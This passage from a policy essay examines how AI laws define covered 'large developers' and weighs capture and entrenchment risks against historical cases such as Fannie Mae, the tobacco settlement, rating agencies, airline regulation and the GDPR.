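Companies will have more reason to fight over the definition of a large developer if the duties become heavier. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Governor Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and emergency powers to shut down AI systems. Avoiding these measures would be worth far more to a company than avoiding a requirement to publish a document.

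### The federal FRONTIER Act

Two Republican members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. The bill set tiers of duties based on the developer's size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the duties included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Franklin said the bill focused on only a "handful of companies".

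If a developer's duties increase in tiers as it grows, rather than all at once at a single threshold, an error in setting any one threshold does less harm. But each additional threshold gives the companies near it another thing to lobby over.

The July bill aimed to set national standards so that rules would not differ from state to state. Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. As under the SAFE AI Act, a company that persuaded Congress to weaken the federal rules could still face stricter state rules, such as Illinois's annual audit requirement.

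### An open class or a list of names

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe frontier AI as the work of five to ten US firms. Anyone who follows the industry could name most of them, so a rule for large developers might seem equivalent to one that names particular companies.

Rules on large developers as a class create incentives to lobby similar to those created by rules aimed at particular companies, since Olson's calculation applies to any small group. But with five companies in the class, the regulator can still compare each one with the others.

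The larger difference appears as the industry changes. Suppose a law passed in 2027 covers six companies. By 2030, two of them have stopped building advanced models and two newcomers have overtaken the rest. If the law lists the original six by name, it still binds the two that stopped and misses the newcomers. To fix this, the legislature has to amend the law, which gives every company another chance to lobby. With an open class, the law stops covering the two former developers when their spending falls below the threshold and starts covering the newcomers when theirs rises above it.

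An open class also makes special treatment harder for one company to keep. If a dominant developer wins legal immunity for "covered developers", a rival gets the same immunity once it is large enough. The dominant developer would still have an advantage until then, and might try to raise the threshold to keep the rival out. But it couldn't keep the immunity to itself permanently without changing the law.

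Legislators can still use general wording to pick out one company. Suppose six developers spend $12 billion, $8 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion, $1.4 billion and $0.9 billion a year. A $1 billion threshold covers five of them, while a $10 billion threshold covers one. Other developers could grow past the higher threshold, but for now it works much like a rule that names the largest company. A rule for developers "founded before 2022" could never apply to a newcomer. Legislators should therefore be able to explain a threshold by the danger it addresses, without referring to which companies it covers.

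California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions so that they continue to cover developers at the frontier. It must favour tests that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but now only the legislature can. That prevents an official from quietly exempting one company, though it also means the definition may become outdated.

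The people who advise on these choices often come from a small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as a main design decision. Ball, one of the report's advisers, now works at OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the California office that receives incident reports. None of this shows that a company influenced the report, but a state that wants advisers with no ties to the industry may have few candidates.

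### Evasion through subsidiaries

A company might try to avoid a size threshold by splitting up. One that spent $3.6 billion a year on covered research, for example, could create four subsidiaries that each spent $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can look behind a company's formal structure, and banking regulators can treat companies under common control as one. Evasion would also be easier to notice in an industry with so few leading firms.

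The state laws address part of the problem by adding together the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control one another or have the same controller. A start-up that trains a frontier model and earns $10 million therefore counts as large if the giant owns it, but may not if the giant provides most of its funding without controlling it.

California's compute test may leave another gap because it counts the computation "the person" used to train the model. Suppose one subsidiary uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another uses 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The total exceeds the threshold, but each subsidiary could argue that its own share does not. A court might reject that argument as an obvious trick. The argument is less likely to work in New York, where the definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert".

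### Dangerous models from small companies

The objection that a small company might build a dangerous model is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would miss a start-up that built one while spending $50 million a year. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that these might require more legislation.

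A fast-growing company can remain outside the heavier state duties for months. The laws use the previous year's revenue, so a developer that earns $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028 does not count as large until January 2029. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger reduces this delay by including planned spending, although the company makes the plans and may underestimate its spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on large developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue that the rules would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would pose new risks, such as more sophisticated deception. This is a good reason to regulate the leading companies, but it doesn't solve the problem of the start-up. If only a few smaller firms had dangerous models, legislators could create a second class for them. If hundreds did, Ball and Ramakrishnan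 admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models might threaten personal liberty, and might not work without international cooperation.

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) makes a related objection. AI is already used in many industries, and Howell argues that managing the risks there matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. A hospital can reduce the harm from an AI model's bad diagnosis by having a doctor check it, whether a large developer or a start-up built the model.

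Ball and Ramakrishnan also want society to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI. They expect frontier models to be especially useful for protecting it. The government might then depend on the largest developers for its defences while also trying to regulate them.

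## Whether regulators tied to a few companies came to serve them

American officials have already had to regulate companies while depending on them. In 2008 the Treasury needed two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to keep mortgages available to home buyers, while their regulator was trying to limit the risks they took. Critics of narrow regulation often cite these two companies, so their history is a good test of the argument against rules that name companies. Cigarette makers, credit rating agencies, airlines and insurers are other test cases. In each case it matters which companies the law singled out, what they gained, whether they gained it through their own influence, what the public lost, and whether a general rule would have done better.

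### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Congress created Fannie Mae during the Great Depression to buy mortgages from lenders, giving them money for new loans. It launched Freddie Mac as a competitor in 1970. The two companies kept some of the mortgages and turned others into securities for investors, promising to pay if the borrowers didn't. They had private shareholders, but investors assumed the government would rescue them and so lent to them at low interest rates. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, citing a Congressional Budget Office study, said about two-thirds of this hidden subsidy reached homeowners. The companies' stakeholders also received a share.

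A 1992 law gave the pair their own safety regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), inside the housing department, HUD. The companies funded it through annual fees, but HUD's *Congressional Justifications for 1998 Budget Estimates* explains that OFHEO could collect only as much as Congress approved, which was then about $15 million a year. The Center for Public Integrity reports that bank regulators did not need this approval, and that the two companies spent $170 million on lobbying over a decade. That averages $17 million a year, more than OFHEO's annual budget in the late 1990s.

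OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) alleges that the company's lobbyists worked to keep OFHEO poorly funded. The report says the aim was to make the office so reliant on Fannie Mae's information and expertise that the company would in effect regulate itself. Theorists of capture expect a regulator with few companies to become dependent on them, but Fannie Mae seems to have sought this dependence deliberately. OFHEO's evidence includes a November 2004 memo to Fannie Mae's chief executive, Franklin Raines, in which its chief operating officer, Daniel Mudd, recalled a time when the company could "write, or have written, rules that worked for us".

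The rules on capital show how much such influence could be worth. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Lockhart (2010), OFHEO's last director, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis in *Testimony of James B. Lockhart* that the 1992 law required $2.50 of capital for every $100 of mortgages the companies held, and 45 cents for every $100 they guaranteed. A 1 per cent loss on the guaranteed mortgages would have been more than twice the capital required for them. Lockhart wanted stricter requirements but could not raise the figures himself because Congress had written them into the statute. The statute therefore protected the companies, although precise statutes can also protect the public by leaving officials little to bargain away.

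OFHEO also failed for years to notice that Fannie Mae was manipulating its accounts. In 1998 interest rates fell and many people repaid their mortgages early, leaving the company with $440 million in unexpected costs. Recording all of it would have wiped out the executives' bonuses. Fannie Mae recorded only $240 million, brought forward a favourable tax adjustment it had planned for the next year, and made a last-minute change using a reserve. It then reported earnings of $3.23 a share, the figure that triggered the maximum bonuses. By 2004 it had overstated its income and capital by an estimated $10.6 billion. Raines received more than $90 million from 1998 to 2003, or about $15 million a year, roughly what it had cost to run OFHEO.

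The examination that uncovered this began in 2003, the year of an accounting scandal at Freddie Mac. According to OFHEO, Fannie Mae's managers told their lobbyists to arrange a congressional request for HUD's inspector general to investigate the examiners. They also sought a clause in a spending bill that would cut OFHEO's budget until its director left.

The inspector general's report did contain criticisms. Inman's *Federal regulator turned tough after Freddie Mac scandal* (2004) recounts that a senior OFHEO official, Stephen Blumenthal, had told examiners to "write those traffic tickets" and had discussed how officials' public statements could hurt Fannie Mae's share price. So by 2004 OFHEO was far from subservient to Fannie Mae, and its account of the company comes from an opponent. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed with OFHEO that two of Fannie Mae's accounting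 practices broke the rules, and it made the company correct its results. The SEC oversees the accounts of thousands of American companies and had no special tie to Fannie Mae, which had volunteered for SEC registration in 2002, partly to improve its image.

OFHEO became stricter still after Lockhart arrived in 2006. It fined Fannie Mae $400 million, froze the growth of its mortgage holdings and kept the 30 per cent extra capital requirement that the previous director had imposed on both companies. It had no power to freeze Freddie Mac's holdings, so Lockhart had to persuade Freddie Mac's board to agree to a freeze. He believes the freezes prevented tens of billions of dollars in losses. National Mortgage News' *Dump OFHEO Officials, Lawmakers Urge* reports that Congress had by then raised OFHEO's budget by half, to $59.2 million. OFHEO still supervised only two companies, so its narrow job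 can't fully explain why it had been so weak before.

### How the rescue came about

Some of this strictness disappeared when the housing market collapsed. *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes how OFHEO refused Fannie Mae's request in August 2007 to hold more mortgages, then relaxed the limit slightly in September and lifted it in March 2008. That March, OFHEO also reduced the extra capital requirement in exchange for a vague promise to raise new money. Lockhart had called the idea "perverse" in an email a few days earlier. Fannie Mae raised new money, but Freddie Mac did not.

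The companies and their allies in Congress had pressed for these changes, but so had the Treasury, which feared that nobody else would buy mortgages, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered. In an email that March, Mudd told a colleague that the outcome depended partly on "whether they need us more". A government that relied on one AI developer to defend its computer networks would give that developer the same kind of bargaining power.

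In the summer of 2008 the Federal Reserve and a bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, examined the finances of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A Federal Reserve official said the Fed had never had access to this information before. The problems were worse than OFHEO's successor agency had led them to expect. Fannie Mae did not record a loan as a loss until the borrower had been behind on payments for two years, much longer than banks could wait. Examiners who had seen many banks' books could recognise this as abnormal, as Shleifer's theory of comparison would predict, whereas OFHEO could compare its two companies mainly with each other.

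The government took control of both companies in September 2008, 38 days after Congress finally gave their regulator stronger powers. By the autumn of 2010 the Treasury had put in about $151 billion, although the companies have since paid back more than that in dividends. Their role in the wider financial crisis is disputed. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Role of Government Affordable Housing Policy* (2009), written by Republican staff, traces the crisis to government support for home ownership, beginning with these two companies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that they contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause, and that they followed Wall Street into risky lending.

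The Commission nevertheless found that the pair had used their political power for decades to avoid effective regulation. The evidence comes close to meeting the standard Carpenter and Moss set for proving capture. Internal documents show what Fannie Mae intended, the capital rules were as weak as it could have wanted, and taxpayers had to cover the losses.

Ordinary banking law would have removed OFHEO's unusual handicaps. Lockhart points out that bank regulators, and even state insurance regulators, had much stronger powers. But such powers would not have guaranteed a good result. The Commission also found that agencies with ample powers failed to use them. The SEC could have required more capital at the big investment banks, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have restrained Citigroup.

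Congress had also given Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac special privileges long before 1992, and much of their political power grew out of those privileges. By the time legislators tried to regulate the two companies, both were rich, and homeowners, builders and many members of Congress wanted to protect them. An AI developer named in a law that only imposed duties on it would lack this source of power, unless it already had some privilege of its own.

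### The tobacco settlement

In November 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states settled claims that the four largest cigarette makers had defrauded the states of money spent on medical care. The four were Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief in Fifth Circuit Tobacco Master Settlement Case* puts the payments at $206 billion and the effect on prices at about 35 cents a pack.

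Damages for past fraud are usually a fixed sum. A company can't easily recover them by raising its prices, because rivals without the debt will undercut it. Under this settlement, each company's payments depended on its current market share. If the cost came to 35 cents a pack, a company that sold another million packs would owe about $350,000 more, so it would treat the payment like a tax and add it to the price. Smokers therefore paid much of the cost. The remaining threat was that a manufacturer outside the settlement could charge 35 cents less.

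The settlement gave the states a reason to deal with that threat, because their payments could shrink if the companies that had joined lost market share. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *NPM Adjustment & Model Statute* sets out two conditions for a cut. The companies' combined share had to fall below 98 per cent of its 1997 level, and an outside firm had to find that the settlement was a significant cause. After roughly the first two percentage points, each further point lost cut the payments by 3 per cent. The share fell from almost 100 per cent in 1997 to about 92 per cent in 2003, enough for a cut of around 18 per cent.

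Troutman Sanders' *MSA Arbitration Heats Up Over Escrow Refunds* explains that a state could avoid the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a law to cancel out the settling companies' cost disadvantage. The model law, described in an Alaska Legislature bill file, required every other manufacturer to join the settlement or put a set sum into escrow, a locked account, for each cigarette it sold in the state. Iowa's statute, *Tobacco Product Manufacturers*, returns whatever is left in the account after 25 years.

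Supporters of these laws reasonably worried that a small manufacturer might sell cigarettes for years and have no money left when the state sued over the harm, so the escrow account would pay any judgment. But that reason would justify a deposit whatever happened to Philip Morris's market share. Tying the deposit to the big companies' lost sales makes sense only as protection from competition.

The early escrow laws let small manufacturers keep their prices low by selling in only a few states and recovering most of their deposits. Maryland's version refunded any deposit above the state's share of what the manufacturer would have paid nationally as a member of the settlement. If a state was entitled to 2 per cent of national payments, a company that sold only there and deposited $10 million, about what it would have owed under the settlement, could leave $200,000 in escrow and get $9.8 million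 back. Most states later repealed the refund.

The four companies influenced these terms directly, because they negotiated them. Heidi Heitkamp, then North Dakota's attorney general, told a state legislative committee that Philip Morris had brought its controller to the talks to explain its sales forecasts. The companies paid a great deal of money and accepted limits on their advertising and lobbying. In return, they settled the states' lawsuits and got laws that raised costs for manufacturers the states had never accused of fraud.

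It is less clear that the public lost. Higher prices discourage smoking, and cheaper cigarettes would not have benefited the public much. The clearest harm was to the states' incentives. Their payments fell when people smoked less, and could fall further when the settling companies lost market share to rivals, so the states now had a financial interest in the success of companies they had just been suing.

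A tax of 35 cents on every pack would have discouraged smoking about as well, and the states would have collected it no matter who made the cigarettes. But the companies wanted an end to the lawsuits, which a tax would not have given them. An AI company facing a large lawsuit might seek a similar bargain, agreeing to expensive audits if the state also imposed them on its rivals.

### Credit rating agencies

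A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Regulators required insurers, and later pension funds, to take ratings into account when they invested. Each new requirement enlarged what an article from Competition Policy International calls the rating agencies' "mandated audience". In 1975 the SEC required brokers to take ratings into account too. It then had to decide whose ratings counted, because otherwise a broker could have paid anyone to rate worthless bonds as safe. It recognised the three agencies that already dominated the business, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

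Any other agency needed a letter from the SEC's staff. The SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007) explains that the staff considered whether the main users of ratings already regarded the agency as credible nationwide. A company selling bonds had little reason to pay for a rating that did not count under the regulations, so a new agency struggled to find the users whose approval it needed to be recognised.

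Almost two decades later, in 1994, the SEC acknowledged that its rules did not define the status and that it had no formal way to monitor the agencies that held it. The Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up the approach as "we know it when we see it". The SEC recognised four more agencies by 2000, but mergers left only the original three by the end of that year, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*. *Regulating the Rating Agencies* (2004), a law article, concludes that the system probably did its clearest harm to would-be competitors.

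These accounts are good evidence of entrenchment but only weak evidence of capture. None shows that the three agencies lobbied for the 1975 rule, and the SEC had a plausible reason of its own for adopting it, because earlier references to "recognized rating manuals" were vague. Officials can give a few companies a protected market just by choosing the most convenient definition.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the 2008 crisis could not have happened without the three rating agencies, whose top ratings made risky mortgage securities easy to sell. But it attributed the agencies' failures to several causes, including flawed computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, and the drive for market share. More competitors might have made the last two problems worse, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating would have had more agencies to try for a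 higher one.

Congress replaced the staff letters with an open registration scheme in 2006. By March 2024 ten agencies had registered, but the largest three still earned 91 per cent of the revenue. Three decades of protection could explain this, since it may have given them a lead that nobody could close. Investors' preference for a few familiar names could also explain it, in which case the SEC's rule mattered less than its critics thought.

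Rating agencies are more like the private verifiers that Ball and Freedman propose for AI than like AI developers. The SEC's experience with rating agencies suggests publishing the criteria for recognizing verifiers before choosing the first ones. It also strengthens the case against letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers.

### Airlines under a general law

The history of American aviation suggests that rules naming particular companies are not the main source of capture. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 applied to the whole industry. It gave federal officials control over which companies could enter or leave the business, where they flew and what they charged, according to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*. The agency that held these powers became the Civil Aeronautics Board, which could also award subsidies and approve mergers.

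The Act did not forbid new airlines, but *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, on the history website Yesterday's Airlines, says the barriers were so high that the Board effectively kept them out. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications to run scheduled domestic services and approved none. Airlines already flying in 1938 had got their licences almost automatically. The law thus protected these airlines about as well as if it had named them.

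Some airlines in California and Texas flew only within their state, so the Board had no control over their fares. In the mid-1970s they charged around half as much as the regulated airlines for trips of similar length. This gave legislators a comparison that the Board could not suppress, and made it easy to explain how much more passengers paid under the Board's regulation.

It is harder to tell whether the Board was serving the airlines or obeying Congress. The Act required it to promote the industry's "sound development", and legislators in 1938 had just seen competition ruin many companies during the Depression. Officials could have refused every newcomer because they believed that was their job. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that pressure from the airlines caused the refusals, which the refusals alone don't provide.

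Congress ended the system despite opposition from most of the large airlines. One Senate committee rewrote its bill over 18 sessions in three months, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. The resulting law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-504* (1978), made the entry of new airlines an official aim of federal policy. The remedy was to take away the power to refuse competitors, since the rule already covered everyone and changing its target would have achieved nothing.

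### Companies that wanted to get off the list

AIG, a giant insurer, had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities without having to set aside capital to back its promises. In 2008 it could not pay, and the government rescued it. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which let a council of financial regulators designate individual companies other than banks as systemically important. The Federal Reserve would then supervise those companies under stricter rules. The council designated AIG, Prudential and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014.

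Critics had predicted that designation would become a privilege. Lenders might conclude that the government would never let a designated company fail, and so charge it less interest, as they had with Fannie Mae. If that benefit had outweighed the cost of supervision, the four companies should have wanted to stay on the list.

The designated companies tried to get off the list. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. General Electric sold most of GE Capital, and the council released the remaining business the same year. After a change of administration, the council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left the list empty less than four years after the last designation.

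These companies evidently saw their status as a burden, one that many of their rivals didn't carry. That supports the earlier objection to the idea that companies shelter behind rules that single them out. It does not rule out the other kind of capture, in which companies get rid of a rule that the public needs. The three ways the companies shed their status differ in this respect. GE Capital became smaller and less dangerous, which was one purpose of the law. MetLife argued in open court against government lawyers, and the judge published her reasons. Officials voted to release AIG and Prudential, and a new president had appointed some of those officials to loosen financial regulation. Whether that vote hurt the public will be unclear unless a company of this kind gets into trouble again.

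A general rule might have dealt with AIG earlier. A law passed in 2000 banned regulation of the kind of contracts AIG sold, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calls it a key turning point on the way to the crisis. A rule requiring anyone who sold such contracts to hold capital against them would have applied to AIG without naming it, and to any competitor that copied it. In 2019 the council decided to address risky activities first and designate companies only if that failed, but it dropped this order of priority in 2023.

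### What the protected companies had in common

Setting the cases side by side shows how poorly the form of the rule predicts the result.

| Case | How the law picked out the companies | What they had that outsiders could not easily get |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | By name | Cheap loans, because investors expected a rescue |
| Tobacco | Four companies signed first, and others could join | Laws that raised outside rivals' costs |
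| Rating agencies | Official recognition, without published criteria | Customers who were required to use their ratings |
| Airlines | General law for the whole industry | Routes that newcomers could not enter |
| AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife | Official designation | Little or nothing that they thought worth keeping |

The companies that ended up with protection all had a benefit that depended on the state and that others could not easily obtain. The four designated financial companies had duties but no benefit they valued. This pattern fits Stigler's view that industries want the state to give them money and control over who enters their market, a view that fits both the airlines and the mortgage companies. A reporting duty alone gives an AI developer no such benefit, but an exclusive government contract would.

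Money can also give public bodies a reason to be lenient. The mortgage companies' allies in Congress controlled OFHEO's budget, and the states' income depended on the tobacco companies' sales. Some laws, such as New York's, charge AI developers a fee to pay for their regulator. If legislators had to approve the amount every year, the developers' allies among them could use the budget to put pressure on the regulator. If the fee rose with the developers' sales and the state came to rely on the revenue, the state might go easy on the developers to protect its income.

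In several cases, outsiders exposed the problem because they had a basis for comparison. The SEC and the bank examiners did so at Fannie Mae, and the unregulated airlines did so through their fares. A legislature can preserve this check under a narrow rule by letting a second agency see the regulated company's records. It also needs to specify which agency decides what, because Fannie Mae's executives and lawyers tried to use the overlap between agencies by encouraging the SEC to challenge OFHEO's authority.

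### What a handful of cases can prove

The airlines show that capture, or at least lasting protection, can occur without a rule that names companies. The four financial companies show that singling a company out does not always give it protection it wants. These counterexamples are enough to refute claims about what always happens, but they do not show which kind of rule is riskier on average, and the argument against naming companies depends on that comparison.

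People remember these regulators because something went wrong. Suppose governments had applied 100 rules to single companies and 100 to whole industries, and 20 in each group ended in capture. Naming companies would then have made no difference to the rate of capture. But a researcher who looked only for scandals among the single-company rules would find the 20 that ended in capture and might never hear about the other 80. General rules have the same problem, since the Civil Aeronautics Board is famous for much the same reason as OFHEO.

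The cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of naming companies in the rules. Fannie Mae had its own law, but it also had a subsidy, a popular mission and a weak regulator. Almost every example involved only a few companies, including the one with general rules. All five cases are American, and three come from finance, where the prospect of a government rescue creates a privilege that an AI company may not have.

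Evidence from individual cases is more reliable than the tally. Mudd's memo, the text of the escrow laws and the SEC's admission that it had no definition show how particular companies gained protection, whatever happened in other cases. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to list rules aimed at single companies without knowing how they turned out, then compare each with a general rule from the same industry and period.

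## Whether rules on large companies protect them from smaller rivals

Entrenchment is easier to measure than capture because researchers can look at market shares and count new companies without finding out what lobbyists intended. A law can also entrench a large company that opposed it, so evidence from laws that no incumbent asked for is useful too.

### Costs that stay the same as a company grows

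Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pass an independent audit each year, and that the audit and the staff who prepare for it cost $5 million whatever the developer's size. That is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 25 per cent for a start-up that earns $20 million.

If a giant with 100 million users and a start-up with 200,000 both charge $100 a year per user, a $5 million audit costs the giant 5 cents per user and the start-up $25. The start-up can't simply raise its price to $125, because the giant can cover its own audit by charging $100.05. If the start-up was making a profit of $4 million a year, it now loses $1 million. It may have to close or sell itself, perhaps to the giant, and investors who expect this may not fund the next start-up.

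Rules protect large companies from smaller rivals only if the cost of complying is fixed. Writing a safety framework takes about as many lawyers at a small company as at a large one. But checking one in every thousand conversations for signs of misuse costs more as the number of users grows, so it takes a similar share of each company's revenue.

Legislators can spare start-ups the burden by exempting companies that earn less than $500 million, the threshold that California, New York and Illinois use for their heavier duties.

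| Annual revenue | Cost if the audit applies to everyone | Cost if it applies only above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% of revenue | Nothing |
| $490 million | About 1% | Nothing |
| $510 million | About 1% | About 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The exemption spares the smallest companies the whole cost of the audit, but it doesn't help a challenger that has just grown past the threshold. Suppose a company keeps 10 per cent of its revenue as profit before paying for the audit. Just below the threshold it makes nearly $50 million, and just above it makes about $45 million because it now pays for the audit. Its profit doesn't return to $50 million until its revenue reaches $550 million, so until then it is worse off than if it had stayed just below the threshold. The audit also costs a company with $510 million in revenue about 20 times as large a share of its revenue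 as it costs the giant.

### What it costs to comply with AI laws

The $5 million figure is invented, and published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern laws that apply to far more than frontier developers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two estimates for the EU's AI Act. A 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues found that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost. The other estimate is that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system.

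A flat cost of €400,000 favours large companies, because it is 2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns €20 million and 0.004 per cent for one that earns €10 billion. A 17 per cent surcharge rises in proportion to what a company spends, so it gives larger companies no particular advantage. The two estimates are equal for a system that costs about €2.4 million. For cheaper systems, which small companies are more likely to build, the flat sum is the heavier burden.

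*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) compares the same estimates with the Act's maximum fines of €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. It argues that companies have good reason to avoid as many of the duties as they can while obeying the letter of the law. Finding ways to do this takes expensive lawyers, which could add to a large company's advantage.

Public agencies in California estimated their own costs under AB 1018, a use-based bill. According to AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, the State Controller's Office expected to spend about $3.55 million from 2025 to 2028 and to need five to seven security staff at the start. A company with the same costs, around $1 million a year, and annual revenue of $20 million would spend 5 per cent of its revenue on them. Agencies may overestimate, though, because a high figure helps them argue for a larger budget or against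 the bill.

AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* describes estimates like these as "notoriously unreliable". It reports an experiment in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok played compliance officers at companies facing new California privacy rules and a federal reporting rule. The chatbots' estimates were much higher than the official ones. They were also guesses, so they aren't necessarily more accurate, but the difference suggests that such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about staff time.

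The uncertainty matters less for state laws on frontier developers. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* estimates that California's law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Even if the heavier duties cost each of them $50 million a year, a start-up below the revenue threshold would pay none of it.

### Websites after the EU's privacy law

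The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given economists their best chance to study a rule that binds companies of all sizes. Since 25 May 2018 it has applied to companies that process the personal data of people in the EU, wherever they are based. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the technology companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, using software that made them look like a French user, and recorded which suppliers the browser contacted on each visit. One week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers, and about three-quarters of the fall came within two days of the deadline.

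Websites mostly dropped the smaller suppliers. Johnson and his co-authors measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. Ten companies with 10 per cent each give an index of 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Across all suppliers the index rose from 146 to 171, or 17 per cent. In advertising it rose by 25 per cent. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Among suppliers other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by about 6 per cent.

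Websites were choosing which suppliers to keep, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they preferred large ones because these had better products or seemed legally safer. The suppliers' own legal bills don't seem to have caused the rise in concentration, at least not directly. Concentration rose by the same 25 points on websites that had installed consent tools as on those that hadn't, which counts against other economists' prediction that large companies would gain because users would more readily consent to share data with companies they knew.

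By the end of 2018, concentration across all suppliers had returned to its original level, although in advertising it was still 6 per cent higher. One explanation is that websites became less careful when no fines came. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Another is that the number of suppliers per website had been growing for years and that growth resumed. Johnson and his co-authors can't separate these explanations because they had no group of comparable websites that the law didn't affect. For the same reason, they put more weight on the sudden drop in May than on the recovery. They measured only market shares, so the study doesn't show whether Google raised its prices.

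### The missing apps

A second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), found much larger effects. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47 per cent.

The apps that disappeared had few users, with a combined market share of about 3 per cent. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, and a law that discourages weak ones also discourages some good ones. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually fall by about a third. They weigh that loss against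 a modest gain in privacy, as the share of new apps asking for access to sensitive information fell from about 50 per cent before the law to about 44 per cent afterwards.

In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), the privacy researchers Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's own removal of apps from its store could explain the disappearances. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps whose developers had not updated them, and it was also deleting copies and apps without a privacy policy. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the privacy law applied. Apple, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop in its store, though the same law applied to it.

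That is a serious objection to blaming the law for the exits, but some evidence still points to the law. Apps that asked for sensitive information were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that didn't, and in a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements. But Google was also removing apps for privacy violations, so the difference in exit rates fits both explanations.

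Google's actions are a less likely explanation for the fall in new apps, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store. But entry fell everywhere, including for developers and users far from Europe, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The study also counts apps rather than companies, so it shows that fewer new apps entered the market but doesn't show whether the largest developers gained the customers those apps would have had.

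Other research mostly agrees that the law was harder on small companies. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) found that profits fell by 8 per cent on average at the companies affected. The fall was almost twice as large at small technology companies, while large ones were barely affected. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation*, reviewed 31 studies and reached a similar conclusion about compliance costs. But Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the law reduced concentration among social media companies and affected large ones more, though this effect had nearly disappeared after 2020. Johnson's survey, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, describes the documented harms to companies as widespread but not universal. The French privacy regulator, CNIL (2025), which enforces the law and so has an interest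 in the answer, warns that researchers can overestimate compliance costs.

The evidence that the privacy law helped Google against smaller suppliers, at least for several months, is better than any evidence that a designated company gained from being designated. Yet the privacy law names no company, and people worried about narrow rules might have considered it very fair.

### French firms with 49 employees

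France exempts small firms from many of its labour rules. A firm with 50 or more employees must create a works council and a health and safety committee, and report detailed information about its staff to the government. A business lobby quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Weary French employers square up as Hollande takes on '50th worker' reform* said that in 2012 France had 1,600 firms with 49 employees and 600 with 50.

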